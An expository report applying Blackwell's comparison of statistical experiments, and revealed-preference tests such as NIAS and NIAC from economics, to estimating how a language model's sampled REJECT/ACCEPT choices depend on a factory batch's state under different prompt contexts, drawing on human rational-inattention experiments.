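# Estimating how a language model's choices depend on the state of the world from its sampled outputs

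## What it means to treat a language model as an experiment

A statistical experiment, as the statistician David Blackwell used the term, is a table of probabilities. The rows are possible states of the world, the columns are outcomes that someone might observe, and each entry is the probability of that outcome in that state. A medical test, for example, has two rows (ill and healthy) and two columns (positive and negative). In papers published in 1951 and 1953, Blackwell worked out when one experiment is at least as good as another for every user, whatever they want to decide.

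We can fill in such a table from the answers of a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. We fix a set of states, give the model a text that carries some information about the state, and record how often the model picks each answer in each state. Doing this with two kinds of text gives two tables, and Blackwell's theory then defines precisely what it means for one kind of text to inform the model's decisions better than the other.

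For example, a model might read a short text about a batch of machine parts and answer REJECT or ACCEPT. The right answer depends on the batch's *state*, which is either defective or sound. The experimenter sets the state and does not tell the model outright. The *context* is the kind of information in the prompt. In context A the text is an inspector's note, and in context B it is a log from sensors on the production line. An *instance* is one particular text within a context, such as a note about hairline cracks on two of ten samples. The *action set* is the fixed list of choices the experimenter sorts every answer into, here REJECT and ACCEPT. Real models also refuse or hedge, so a real action set needs options for those answers, but two actions are enough to explain the theory.

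### Why the same prompt gives different answers

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any text it receives, it computes a score $z_i$ for every token $i$ in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P(\text{next token is } i) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The software picks the next token at random with those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Suppose that after a certain inspector's note only REJECT and ACCEPT have an appreciable probability (treating each as a single token), and that the score for REJECT is higher by 2.94. Since $e^{2.94}$ is about 19, the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05. Twenty runs of the same prompt will produce one ACCEPT on average. The software divides the scores by a number called the temperature before computing the probabilities, and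 changing the temperature makes this randomness larger or smaller. If the model writes out reasoning before its answer, the reasoning is also sampled at random. A different word in its second sentence shifts the scores for everything after it, so two runs can end in opposite verdicts.

A single answer, or *draw*, is therefore weak evidence about the probability that produced it, and the obvious remedy is to sample many times. Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) do this in *Multi-agent decision making*, which applies Blackwell's framework to several language models answering the same multiple-choice question, each with private information from its own training data. They approximate each model's distribution over the answer options from repeated responses, and they show that voting or debate among the models cannot carry more information than all that private information pooled. They compare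 ways of combining models, whereas the factory example keeps the model the same and varies the text.

### The choice table

The object to estimate is the *choice table*, the probability of each action in each state under one context, written $P(a \mid s, c)$ for action $a$, state $s$ and context $c$. Economists call such data state-dependent stochastic choice data. With two actions, two numbers fix the whole table:

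$$p = P(\text{REJECT} \mid \text{defective}), \qquad q = P(\text{REJECT} \mid \text{sound})$$

Chance enters the table twice. The state does not determine the text, because inspectors write different notes about equally bad batches, and the text does not determine the answer, because of token sampling. The chain runs from the state to an instance, from the instance through the model to an action:

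$$P(a \mid s, c) = \sum_x P(x \mid s, c)\, P(a \mid x)$$

Here $x$ runs over the instances. The last factor does not depend on $s$ because the model has access to the state only through the text. Given the same note, the model is equally likely to answer REJECT whether the batch is defective or sound.

Invented numbers make the sum concrete. Let inspectors write three sorts of note:

| Note | Share of notes on defective batches | Share of notes on sound batches | P(REJECT) after this note |
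|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions cracks | 3/4 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Vague | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0.35 |
| Finds nothing wrong | 0 | 3/4 | 0.15 |

For defective batches the sum is ¾ × 0.95 + ¼ × 0.35 = 0.80, and for sound ones it is ¼ × 0.35 + ¾ × 0.15 = 0.20. Context A's choice table, in the order $(p, q)$, is (0.80, 0.20). A thousand draws from one vague note would estimate the 0.35 precisely but leave the 0.80 unknown, because sampling one prompt repeatedly estimates only $P(a \mid x)$. Estimating the choice table also requires sampling across instances.

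### Garbling and Blackwell's theorem

Suppose a clerk receives the model's answers under context A and forwards them, but corrupts some. He rolls a die for each answer, and on a six he changes REJECT to ACCEPT or ACCEPT to REJECT. The forwarded answers are a *garbling* of the original experiment, a random relabelling of its outcomes by a rule that does not depend on the state. The clerk's rule meets this condition because he has not seen the parts. If he had, and changed his rule accordingly, he could add information as well as destroy it.

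*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (Liang, 2022) gives an example of a garbling that adds no randomness. The example compares one reading of a signal that is right three times in four with two independent readings of the same signal. The single reading is a garbling of the pair because someone who has both readings can discard the second.

In symbols, write each choice table as a matrix with a row for each state and a column for each action. Table $B$ is a garbling of table $A$ if there is a matrix $G$, with non-negative entries and rows that sum to one, such that

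$$B = A\,G$$

The entry of $G$ in row $a$ and column $b$ is the probability that outcome $a$ turns into outcome $b$.

A second way to compare tables is by what they are worth to someone. Let a manager read the model's answer and then choose what to do with the batch. She has prior odds $\pi(s)$ on the states and a payoff $u(d, s)$ for doing $d$ in state $s$, and she picks the best $d$ after each answer. Her expected payoff is

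$$V(A) = \sum_a \max_d \sum_s \pi(s)\, P(a \mid s, A)\, u(d, s)$$

The manager can overrule the model. If she knows it accepts too many bad batches, she may scrap a batch after an ACCEPT. Blackwell's comparison is about how much the answers reveal to a reader who uses them well, so a model that rejected every sound batch and accepted every defective one would score perfectly.

By Blackwell's theorem, $B$ is a garbling of $A$ if and only if $V(A) \ge V(B)$ for every set of options, every payoff function and every prior. When this holds, $A$ ranks at least as high as $B$ in the *Blackwell order*. *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling* (2026) describes the result as a dual representation that links instrumental value to the ways noise can be added. de Oliveira, Ishii and Lin (2026), in *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information*, list a third equivalent condition: a decision maker who reads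 $A$ can achieve any pattern of behaviour across states that she could achieve by reading $B$.

If $B$ is a garbling of $A$, then $A is worth at least as much to a manager as $B$, because she can run the clerk's procedure on $A$ herself and then do whatever she would have done with $B$. It is harder to prove the converse, that if $A$ is worth at least as much as $B$ in every decision problem, then a single matrix $G$ garbles $A$ into $B$. QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments*, an online lecture with code, sketches the argument. It separates convex sets with a hyperplane to show that $A$ spreads the reader's beliefs further from the prior than $B$ does, and then recovers the garbling from that spread. In the factory, with even prior odds, an answer under (0.80, 0.20) moves the probability of a defect to 0.8 or 0.2, while an answer under (0.70, 0.30) moves it only to 0.7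 or 0.3.

The theorem also applies within the chain from state to action. Bertschinger and Rauh (2013), in *The Blackwell relation defines no lattice*, point out that when an agent observes a signal and then acts on it, deterministically or at random, the table of actions by state is a garbling of the signal. The 0.95, 0.35 and 0.15 in the table of notes are such a garbling. Three notes in four identify the state with certainty, but none of the model's answers does. A choice table therefore gives a lower bound on the information the context contains about the state, and estimating how much more it contains is a separate problem.

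### The test for two states and two actions

No one can check every decision problem. With two states and two actions no one has to, because the matrix $G$ has only two free numbers and simple algebra finds them. Assume $p \ge q$ in both tables, which costs nothing, since the analyst can swap the action labels of a table where it fails. Then $A$ ranks above $B$ if and only if both of these hold:

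$$\frac{p_A}{q_A} \ge \frac{p_B}{q_B} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1-q_A}{1-p_A} \ge \frac{1-q_B}{1-p_B}$$

The first ratio is how many times more likely a REJECT is when the batch is defective than when it is sound, so it measures how strongly a REJECT points to a defective batch. The second measures how strongly an ACCEPT points to a sound batch.

To see where the conditions come from, let $g_1$ be the probability that the clerk forwards a REJECT unchanged and $g_0$ the probability that he turns an ACCEPT into a REJECT. Matching both rows of $B$ requires

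$$p_B = g_1 p_A + g_0(1-p_A), \qquad q_B = g_1 q_A + g_0(1-q_A)$$

For $p_A > q_A$ these two equations have exactly one solution:

$$g_0 = \frac{p_A q_B - q_A p_B}{p_A - q_A}, \qquad g_1 = \frac{p_B(1-q_A) - q_B(1-p_A)}{p_A - q_A}$$

A solution is a garbling only if $g_0$ and $g_1$ both lie between 0 and 1. The first ratio condition is a rearrangement of $g_0 \ge 0$, and the second is a rearrangement of $g_1 \le 1$. The other two bounds then follow, because $p_B \ge q_B$ implies $g_1 \ge g_0$. If a ratio is undefined because its denominator is zero, as happens for a model that never rejects a sound batch, the cross-multiplied forms $p_A q_B \ge p_B q_A$ and $(1-q_A)(1-p_B) \ge (1-q_B)(1-p_A)$ still apply.

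Liu (2026) proves a more general result in *Blackwell Boundaries*. If an experiment has as many outcomes as there are states, and their likelihood ratios are in general position, it ranks above another experiment exactly when all of the other's likelihood ratios lie within the simplex spanned by its own. For two states the simplex is an interval, so this reduces to the same test, that $B$'s ratios must lie between $A$'s. Liu's proof also constructs the garbling explicitly.

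Now let the sensor log, context B, have the choice table (0.70, 0.30). Context A has ratios 0.80/0.20 = 4 and 0.80/0.20 = 4. Context B has 0.70/0.30, about 2.33, twice. A ranks above B. The formulas give $g_0 = 1/6$ and $g_1 = 5/6$, which is the clerk with his die:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.2 \\ 0.2 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 5/6 & 1/6 \\ 1/6 & 5/6 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.3 \\ 0.3 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix}$$

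Randomly flipping one in six of the answers given under the inspector's note makes them statistically identical to the answers given under the sensor log. In the opposite direction, the formulas give $g_0 = -0.25$ and $g_1 = 1.25$, which are not probabilities, so corrupting the sensor-log answers cannot reproduce the answers given under the inspector's note.

This test is less strict than requiring one experiment to be better on both $p$ (sensitivity) and $1-q$ (specificity), but the two are easy to confuse. *Simple methods for evaluating and comparing binary experiments* (Weber, 2009) uses the same two ratios, called confidence parameters, but wrongly states that Blackwell's order requires the stricter condition. In Weber's own example, one diagnostic test has $(p, q)$ = (0.70, 0.45) and another has (0.60, 0.20). Weber calls them incomparable in Blackwell's sense because the first has higher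 sensitivity. But the second has higher ratios, 3 and 2 against about 1.6 and 1.8, and its results can be garbled to reproduce the first test by keeping a positive with probability 0.95 and turning a negative into a positive with probability 0.325. This gives a positive rate of 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.325 = 0.70 for patients with the disease and 0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.325 = 0.45 for those without. The first test's extra sensitivity comes from calling more people positive, which anyone with the second test's results could also do. Comparisons between models can go wrong in the same way, because a context that only makes a model more likely to say REJECT will raise $p$.

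### Contexts with no ranking

A further context, C, is a photograph of one part from the batch, with the choice table (0.60, 0.05). Its ratios are 0.60/0.05 = 12 and 0.95/0.40, about 2.4, compared with 4 and 4 for the inspector's note. A REJECT is therefore much stronger evidence after the photograph than after the note, and an ACCEPT is weaker. Neither table is a garbling of the other, so by Blackwell's theorem some manager must prefer A and another must prefer C.

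They are easy to find. Suppose half of all batches are defective, and let each manager pay one price for shipping a defective batch and another for scrapping a sound one. The expected losses per batch, when she makes the best use of each answer, are:

| Cost of shipping a defective batch | Cost of scrapping a sound batch | Loss with A | Loss with B | Loss with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.225 |
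| 3 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.275 |

A manager who fears shipping defects prefers the note, while one who hates waste prefers the photograph. If the first manager gets the photograph instead, her best option is to ignore the model and scrap everything, which gives the 0.50. The garbling guarantees that the column for B is never below the column for A.

De Oliveira and colleagues plot the behaviour that an experiment makes possible in a unit square. The horizontal axis is the probability of taking one action in the first state, and the vertical axis is the probability of taking the same action in the second. For context A, the region is a parallelogram with corners at (0, 0), (0.8, 0.2), (1, 1) and (0.2, 0.8). The point for B, (0.7, 0.3), falls inside it. The point for C, (0.6, 0.05), falls outside, and C's own parallelogram leaves out A's corner. Their running example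 compares two symptoms as evidence about whether a patient has Covid or flu, which are equally likely. Cough occurs in 90% of Covid patients and 50% of flu patients, and fever in 50% and 90%. For a treatment worth 30 to a Covid patient and −20 to a flu patient, deciding by cough yields 8.5 on average and deciding by fever yields 6.5. For a treatment worth 30 to a flu patient and −20 to a Covid patient, the two figures are reversed. They note that sources will often be unranked because the order is so demanding, and Liang likewise warns students not to expect a ranking in general.

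One response is to compare experiments on fewer decision problems. *On the Monotonicity of Information Measures* (2024) compares Blackwell's order with one from the statistician Erich Lehmann, which covers only problems where states and actions both have a natural order and higher actions suit higher states. With two states, Blackwell's own requirement already takes fewer checks than it appears to. Börgers (2023), in *Notes on Blackwell Dominance with Only Two States of the World*, breaks every two-state decision problem into yes-or-no problems with a single cutoff, such as "scrap the batch if the probability of a defect exceeds $\kappa$". He then shows that one needs to check the comparison only at cutoffs equal to the beliefs that the better experiment produces. A two-column table produces two beliefs, so there are two inequalities to check. The result also covers tables with more columns,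 so the problem remains manageable with an added refusal category.

### Why a ranking needs more from the data than an accuracy gap

Accuracy ranks every context. With half the batches defective, the model is right 80% of the time under A, 77.5% under C and 70% under B. Because an accuracy difference is a single number, the only statistical worry is whether its sign is real. But the ranking can change with the base rate. If one batch in ten is defective, accuracy is still 80% under A but rises to 91.5% under C. The Blackwell order avoids this problem because it depends only on the choice table, which doesn't include the base rate. Accuracy can also miss a ranking that exists. In Liang's example, two readings of the signal rank strictly above one, but the second reading doesn't improve accuracy when the states are equally likely, since guesses are right three times in four with either one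 reading or two.

The price of the stronger claim is that two inequalities must hold together, and either can be close while accuracy is not. Compare C with B. The photograph's ratios are 12 and 2.375, the sensor log's are 2.333 and 2.333, so C ranks above B. Lower C's 0.60 to 0.59 and its second ratio drops to 2.317, at which point the ranking is gone. The accuracy gap between the two contexts has meanwhile gone from 7.5 points to 7. An experimenter with a few hundred draws cannot tell 0.60 from 0.59, and so could report the accuracy gap with some confidence and the ranking with hardly any. (How many draws would settle such a case is a question of sampling error.)

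Sampling error affects the estimated ratio even more when the probabilities are small. C's ratio of 12 comes from a model that rejects 5% of sound batches, which is ten rejections in 200 draws. Five more rejections would lower the estimated ratio to 8, and five fewer would raise it to 24. Either change would move measured accuracy by only slightly more than one percentage point.

A different problem arises with three states. Suppose batches are good, marginal or bad, and the model still answers only REJECT or ACCEPT. The clerk's rule still has two free numbers but must now match three rows. An exact match is possible only if the true probabilities happen to satisfy an extra condition, which Liu's extension of the simplex result to experiments with fewer outcomes than states includes explicitly. Estimates will almost never satisfy it, even when the second context really is a garbling of the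 first. QuantEcon's code searches for a garbling numerically by minimising the mismatch between $B$ and $AG$. On exact tables from a two-state example, it leaves a residual of about 0.000000005 in the direction where a garbling exists and 0.14 in the direction where none does. On tables of counted answers with three states and two actions, the residual is practically never zero in either direction, so the experimenter has to decide how large a mismatch to attribute to chance.

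## What choices reveal about information: theory and experiments with people

Economists borrowed the choice table from psychology. Perception researchers have long shown people two slightly different stimuli, such as two weights, and recorded how often people call each one heavier. The researcher knows the right answer, so the records give the probability of each response in each state. Caplin and Dean (2014), in *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*, trace such data to the Weber–Fechner laws on the limits of perceptual discrimination.

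Economists needed the choice table because their usual method, revealed preference, infers what people want from what they choose, which works only if people know what they are choosing between. Shoppers often don't know this. Caplin and Dean cite a study of how purchases depend on whether the posted price includes sales tax. It found that buyers were not fully aware of the tax. Nobody can observe directly what a shopper noticed, but an outsider can use a choice table to work out what the shopper must at least have noticed, and to test whether the shopper used it well. An experimenter wants to learn the same two things from a language model's choice table.

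### Testing whether choices make sense given some information

Suppose a chooser receives a private signal about the state, updates beliefs by Bayes' rule and picks the action with the highest expected payoff. The observer knows the payoffs $u(a, s)$ and the base rate $\pi(s)$, but not the signal. Caplin and Martin (2011), in *A Testable Theory of Imperfect Perception*, the draft of an article published in 2015, worked out which choice tables such a person could produce. The condition now goes by the name No Improving Action Switches, or NIAS. In the form that Caplin, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning*, give it, with the symbols changed to match the earlier section, it requires for every action $a$ and every alternative $b$ that

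$$\sum_s \pi(s)\,P(a \mid s)\,u(a,s) \;\ge\; \sum_s \pi(s)\,P(a \mid s)\,u(b,s)$$

If replacing $a$ with $b$ every time the chooser picked $a$ would raise the total payoff, the chooser misused the signal, whatever it was, because the chooser could have switched to $b$ whenever they were about to pick $a$. If no such replacement would raise the payoff, the choices are optimal for at least one signal, which is one that recommends an action. The condition that no replacement helps is therefore both necessary and sufficient for the choices to be optimal under some signal.

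In the factory example, let shipping a defective batch cost $L$ and scrapping a sound one cost $K$, and let half of all batches be defective. Turning every REJECT into an ACCEPT must not help, so $pL \ge qK$. Turning every ACCEPT into a REJECT must not help either, so $(1-q)K \ge (1-p)L$. Together these give

$$\frac{1-p}{1-q} \;\le\; \frac{K}{L} \;\le\; \frac{p}{q}$$

For each context there is a range of cost ratios at which its choices make sense:

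| Context | $(p, q)$ | Lowest $K/L$ | Highest $K/L$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, inspector's note | (0.80, 0.20) | 0.25 | 4 |
| B, sensor log | (0.70, 0.30) | 0.43 | 2.33 |
| C, photograph | (0.60, 0.05) | 0.42 | 12 |

If shipping a defect costs three times as much as scrapping a sound batch, $K/L$ is 0.33. Context A passes, and B and C fail. At those costs, scrapping a batch is cheaper on average than shipping it when the chance of a defect is above 25%, but a batch that gets an ACCEPT under the sensor log still has a 30% chance of a defect.

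The ends of each range are the ratios from the Blackwell test, with one inverted, so one context ranks above another exactly when its range contains the other's. A's range contains B's, and neither A's nor C's contains the other.

Unlike the Blackwell order, NIAS also depends on the base rate. Caplin and Martin work through a case in which one state has probability 0.8 and both errors cost the same, where the condition is $p \ge 0.75 + 0.25q$. The inspector's note just meets it, since 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.80. If more than 80% of batches were defective, anyone with equal error costs would do better to scrap everything than to follow the model.

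A model can pass NIAS without making full use of its prompt. NIAS tests whether *some* information would justify the choices, and the prompt may well contain more than that. In the example with three sorts of inspector's note, a reader who made full use of the notes would be certain after three in four and would guess after the vague ones, and so would be right 87.5% of the time. The model is right 80% of the time, partly because it accepts one in twenty of the batches whose note mentions cracks. Accepting those batches is a mistake, but the choice table for context A still passes NIAS at equal costs, because the table doesn't record which note came before which answer.

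### Information that leaves no trace in choices

By Bayes' rule, each action in a choice table comes with a probability for each state:

$$\gamma_a(s) = \frac{\pi(s)\,P(a \mid s)}{\sum_{s'} \pi(s')\,P(a \mid s')}$$

Caplin and Dean call this the revealed posterior. If the chooser took the same action at several beliefs, the revealed posterior is a weighted average of those beliefs. Caplin and Dean prove that the chooser's real information is at least as informative, in the Blackwell order, as the revealed posteriors, because acting on a signal garbles it.

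The gap between the two can be arbitrarily large. Suppose scrapping a sound batch costs three times as much as shipping a defective one, so rejecting is worthwhile only when the chance of a defect is above 75%. Inspectors write two kinds of note. The chance of a defect is 60% after a worrying note and 30% after a reassuring one. Half the batches are defective, so two-thirds of the notes must be worrying. A chooser who understands every note perfectly still accepts every batch, because both chances are below 75%. The choice table is (0, 0), the same as for someone who never read the notes, and the revealed posterior equals the base rate.

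The notes still have value. A manager who loses 1 from either error would scrap after a worrying note and ship after a reassuring one, for an expected loss of 0.37 per batch, compared with 0.50 without the notes. If the chooser had faced her payoffs, the choice table would have been (0.80, 0.53). The table would have changed only because of the payoffs, since the notes and the chooser's understanding of them are the same in both cases.

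A flat table may therefore mean only that no available belief was strong enough to change the action. It can't show that a context carries no information, or that the chooser failed to take it in. If an experimenter compares two contexts under different payoffs, stated or implied, the resulting ranking of the contexts could come from the payoffs alone.

### Comparing decisions when the experiments are unknown

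An observer who has only the choice tables from two contexts can sometimes tell which context was worth more to the chooser. In *Comparison of Decisions under Unknown Experiments*, Caplin and Martin (2021) give a necessary and sufficient condition for every experiment consistent with one set of decisions to have a higher value of information than every experiment consistent with the other. Their *Framing, Information, and Welfare* applies similar reasoning to how sellers or regulators present product information to consumers, and characterises when one presentation leaves consumers robustly better off.

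When the payoffs are known and both contexts share a base rate and an action set, a condition follows directly from the definitions. (Caplin and Martin's own theorem may take a different form and cover more.) Call an experiment consistent with a choice table if someone who acted optimally on it could have produced that table. The most anyone can earn from the experiment in this decision problem is then what the chooser did earn:

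$$V = \sum_s \sum_a \pi(s)\,P(a \mid s)\,u(a,s)$$

The right-hand side contains only the table, the base rate and the payoffs, so all experiments consistent with one table have the same value, and experiments consistent with different tables can be compared by their average payoffs. With half the batches defective and a loss of 1 for each error, the losses worked out earlier were 0.20 per batch for the inspector's note and 0.225 for the photograph. Both tables pass NIAS, so consistent experiments exist for both. Every experiment consistent with the note's table is worth 0.025 more per batch than every experiment consistent with the photograph's, which ranks the two contexts even though the Blackwell order does not.

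If the observer doesn't know the costs, the comparison has to hold at every cost ratio for which both tables pass NIAS. For A and C these are the ratios from 0.42 to 4. The note does better than the photograph when

$$p_A - p_C \;\ge\; \frac{K}{L}\,(q_A - q_C)$$

which is 0.20 ≥ 0.15 × $K/L$, so only for ratios up to 4/3. Above that the photograph is better, and the ranking is gone. A against B gives 0.10 ≥ −0.10 × $K/L$, which always holds.

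With two states, two actions and unknown costs, this requirement is equivalent to the Blackwell test. At either end of a table's range of cost ratios, its choices earn no more than always picking one action would, so its information is worthless there. If two ranges overlap and neither contains the other, A's information is worthless and B's is not at one end of the overlap, and the reverse is true at the other end. A ranking can therefore hold across the whole overlap only if one range lies inside the other. In this small case, the two kinds of claim differ only when the payoffs are known.

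A Blackwell ranking of the tables applies to a manager who sees only the model's answers, and it holds for every decision problem that manager might face. The comparison of unknown experiments is instead about the information the chooser used to produce the answers, and it holds only for the chooser's own decision problem.

Neither one ranks the contexts themselves for every purpose. Suppose inspectors write just two kinds of note, which leave an 80% and a 20% chance of a defect, and the model acts on them to produce (0.80, 0.20). The sensor log contains an alarm code on 20% of defective batches and on no sound ones. It shows a drift pattern on 50% of defective batches and 30% of sound ones, and otherwise looks normal. A model that rejects after an alarm or a drift produces (0.70, 0.30), so the note's table ranks above the log's. But a manager who scraps a batch only if she is at least 90%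 sure of a defect would have no use for the notes, while she could act on the log's alarm codes because they make a defect certain. Ranking the two tables therefore supports the claim that the note informs the model's decisions better, but not the claim that it contains more information about the batch.

### Counting balls for money

*Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention* (Dean and Neligh, 2017) reports the most direct test of these ideas with people. Students from New York University and Columbia saw a screen with 100 balls, some red and some blue. The state was the number of red balls. In the simplest version there were either 49 or 51, each equally likely, and students earned a reward for picking the action that matched the state. They knew the base rate before they saw the screen. Because there was no time limit, anyone willing to count the balls could have been right nearly every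 time, though very few did count. The experiment therefore measured how much effort students chose to make, rather than how well they could see.

Each student faced the same decision problem 50 or 75 times, with the balls randomly rearranged each time so that nobody could learn a pattern. In this report's terms, every trial was a new instance of the same context. In the experiments where the exact size of payoffs mattered, Dean and Neligh paid in probability points, each of which added one percentage point to the chance of winning a fixed prize. Under expected utility theory, 40 points are worth exactly eight times as much as 5 points, which is not true of dollars. The observer therefore knows $u$ without having to guess anyone's attitude to risk.

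In their second experiment, 52 students each made 50 choices at each of four reward levels. The table gives the pooled frequencies, with accuracy and the two ratios from the Blackwell test worked out from them:

| Points for a correct answer | P(action $a$), 49 red | P(action $a$), 51 red | Accuracy | Ratio after $a$ | Ratio after $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 67% | 1.85 | 2.31 |
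| 40 | 0.76 | 0.34 | 71% | 2.24 | 2.75 |
| 70 | 0.78 | 0.33 | 72% | 2.36 | 3.05 |
| 95 | 0.78 | 0.28 | 75% | 2.79 | 3.27 |

Both ratios rise at every step, so on these point estimates each reward level ranks above the one before it in the Blackwell order. The screens were equally hard throughout, but people looked more closely at each successive level.

Caplin and Dean test whether people adjust their attention sensibly with a condition called No Improving Attention Cycles, or NIAC. They assume that information has a cost, which the observer can't see, and look for choices that no cost could explain. In their example there are two equally likely states. One problem pays 10 for a correct answer in the first state and 20 in the second, and the chooser is right two times in three. Another problem pays 10 in both states, and there the chooser is right three times in four. The chooser earns 10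 on average in the first problem and 7.5 in the second, for a total of 17.5. If the chooser swapped the levels of attention, the total would be 11.25 + 6.67, or about 17.92. The swap would use the same two levels of attention, so the total cost would be the same under any cost function, and no cost function can make the original allocation optimal. Caplin and Dean prove that if choices pass both NIAS and NIAC, some cost function does explain them.

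For the ball task, NIAC requires only that accuracy not fall as the reward rises, and the pooled data meet this condition. In tests of individual students, 81% showed no significant violation of either NIAC or NIAS, 17% violated NIAC alone and 2% violated NIAS alone. Dean and Neligh also tried the cost function that economists most often assume, in which the cost of attention is proportional to Shannon's mutual information (the average reduction in uncertainty about the state). Accuracy rose more slowly with the reward than this function predicts.

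A stricter hypothesis is that people have a fixed capacity, and that rewards change only how they use it. *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* (Caplin, Martin and colleagues, 2026), a revision of the 2025 paper, shows that choices fit this hypothesis if and only if no one could do better in one problem by using the pattern of choices from another. In the ball task, this means accuracy must be the same at every reward. Students earned 3.34 points on average when a correct answer was worth 5 points, but would have earned about 3.55 with the accuracy they achieved when it was worth 40. Accuracy was higher at the higher reward in all six pairwise comparisons, and the joint test rejects fixed capacity (p < 0.01).

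The same test, however, found no significant departure from fixed capacity when people judged the size of an angle on a screen, a task on which it is hard to do better by trying harder. Caplin and colleagues also report on a machine-learning system that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. When the experimenters varied the loss function used to train it, the system violated the fixed-capacity condition but did not violate NIAS or NIAC. Training with a different loss function changes a model's weights, whereas mentioning higher stakes in a language model's prompt does not, although the model may well write a longer reasoning trace.

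### When the options or the base rate change

Dean and Neligh's other experiments give reason not to treat a choice table as a fixed property of a chooser and a type of text. In the first, 28 students chose between a safe option worth 50 points and an option $b$ worth slightly more than 50 in one state and less in the other, so they had little reason to look closely. The experimenters then added an option $c$, worth 100 points in the state where $b$ was bad and nothing in the state where $b$ was good. In the state where $b$ was the best choice, students picked it 28.3% of the time before $c$ was added and 55.6% after. Adding $c$ made it worth finding out the state, and students who did so could tell when $b$ was the best choice.

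Standard models in which people have random tastes, or receive a noisy signal of fixed quality, rule this out, because in them a new option can never make an old one more likely to be chosen. In practice, someone who adds an action such as "send for further inspection" to a table of a language model's answers can't assume that the other columns will shrink in proportion.

In the third experiment, 54 students had to tell 47 red balls from 53 for a prize of $10, and the announced probability of 47 rose from 0.5 to 0.85. At 0.5, they picked the action for 47 on 77% of the screens where it was right and 29% of those where it was wrong. At 0.85, they picked it on 91% and 51%. Students leaned towards the likelier answer, as they should have, and NIAS held at the pooled level, though only just at 0.85. But the Blackwell test ranks neither table above the other, because the ratio for the action that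 matches 47 falls from 2.66 to 1.78 while the ratio for the other action rises from 3.09 to 5.44. Once the choice tables are fixed, their Blackwell order doesn't depend on the base rate, but the tables themselves can depend on the base rate that the chooser has in mind. Two prompts that differ only in a remark about how common defects are could therefore produce tables that the Blackwell order doesn't rank.

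The fourth experiment varied the number of states from 8 to 20, with two actions. When the states were counts of balls, accuracy depended on how far the count was from the cutoff, even among states with identical payoffs. When people had to find the most frequent letter in a grid and say which half of the alphabet it came from, accuracy was about the same in every state. Merging several underlying facts into one state, such as hairline cracks and missing bolts into "defective", is harmless in tasks like the letter task, but in tasks like the ball task the choice probabilities for the merged state depend on how often each fact occurs.

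### What carries over to a language model

The lower bound applies to any model because it doesn't assume rationality. The comparison of unknown experiments is less robust because it treats the average payoff as the value of the information, which is correct only if the chooser uses the information optimally. The model that accepts batches after reading about cracks doesn't, so its average payoff understates the value of the information in its notes.

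The assumption about payoffs needs the most work. Dean and Neligh could pay people, but a prompt can only describe the cost of shipping defects, and the model may ignore the description, misread it or answer as if other costs applied. One can still run NIAS in reverse and look for a stable cost ratio that fits the answers. The base rate has to vary for this test to have power, because with half the batches defective, every table with $p \ge q$ passes at equal costs. Suppose a model produces (0.80, 0.20) whether the prompt gives the share of defective batches as 10% or 90%. At 10%, the table satisfies NIAS only if $K/L$ is between 0.03 and 0.44, and at 90% only if it is between 2.25 and 36. These ranges don't overlap, so the model is not acting on the base rate, or not on stable payoffs.

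Caplin and Martin's theory assumes that people have already learned by trial and error what tends to follow from each action, but it does not describe that learning. A language model that starts afresh with every prompt has had no such practice on this factory's batches. Starting afresh also has an advantage, because separate calls to an unchanged model do not drift when nothing carries over from one to the next. People tire or improve over 200 screens, and Dean and Neligh had to consider both.

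Asking the model how likely a defect is may not reveal the beliefs behind its choices. Dean and Neligh could have asked people for their beliefs, but recorded only their choices. A later manuscript of their paper, *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention* (2023), explains that people may have no direct access to the beliefs behind their decisions, or may find them hard to put into words. Models probably have the same problem. Even if they don't, a stated probability is an answer to a different question, with its own choice table.

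Pooling is the last assumption, and for rankings it is more dangerous than it looks. NIAS survives it. If every student satisfies the inequality for the same payoffs, so does their average, because the inequality is linear in the choice probabilities. A Blackwell ranking need not survive. Take two models, or two wordings of the same question, with these invented tables:

| | Context A | Context B |
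|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | (0.60, 0) | (0.60, 0) |
| Model 2 | (1.00, 0.40) | (0.50, 0.20) |
| Average | (0.80, 0.20) | (0.55, 0.10) |

For model 1, the two contexts are equivalent. For model 2, B is a garbling of A in which half of the REJECTs become ACCEPTs. A therefore ranks at least as high as B for each model. When the two models' answers are averaged, neither context ranks above the other, and the ratio after a REJECT is 4 for A and 5.5 for B. The ratio is higher for B because model 1, which rejects only defective batches, gives a larger share of the REJECTs in that context.

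Pooled data can also look more precise than they are. Accuracy in the ball task was 71% at 40 points and 75% at 95 points. Treating the 5,200 choices as independent would give a p-value of about 0.001 for the difference. Dean and Neligh accounted for each student making many of those choices, and found the difference significant only at the 10% level. Repeated draws from one inspector's note are correlated, like repeated choices by one student, and an analysis that treats them as independent can find rankings that the data don't support.

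## Choosing the states, the contexts and the actions

The numbers in the factory's choice tables so far are invented. To get a table from a real model, an experimenter has to decide what counts as a defective batch, where the notes come from, what to tell the model about costs, and how to record an answer that is neither REJECT nor ACCEPT. Several of these decisions can reverse a ranking without leaving any sign in the data.

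### States

The states must be mutually exclusive and must cover every batch in the experiment. "Defective" and "sound" meet this requirement only if there is a rule for classifying a batch with one bad part in two hundred. A sensible rule puts two batches in the same state if the same action is right for both. As the experiments with people showed, the choice probabilities for a merged state can depend on the mix of facts inside it, so the mix must be the same in every context. The easiest way to guarantee this is to create the batches first and then derive both the inspector's note and the sensor log from each one.

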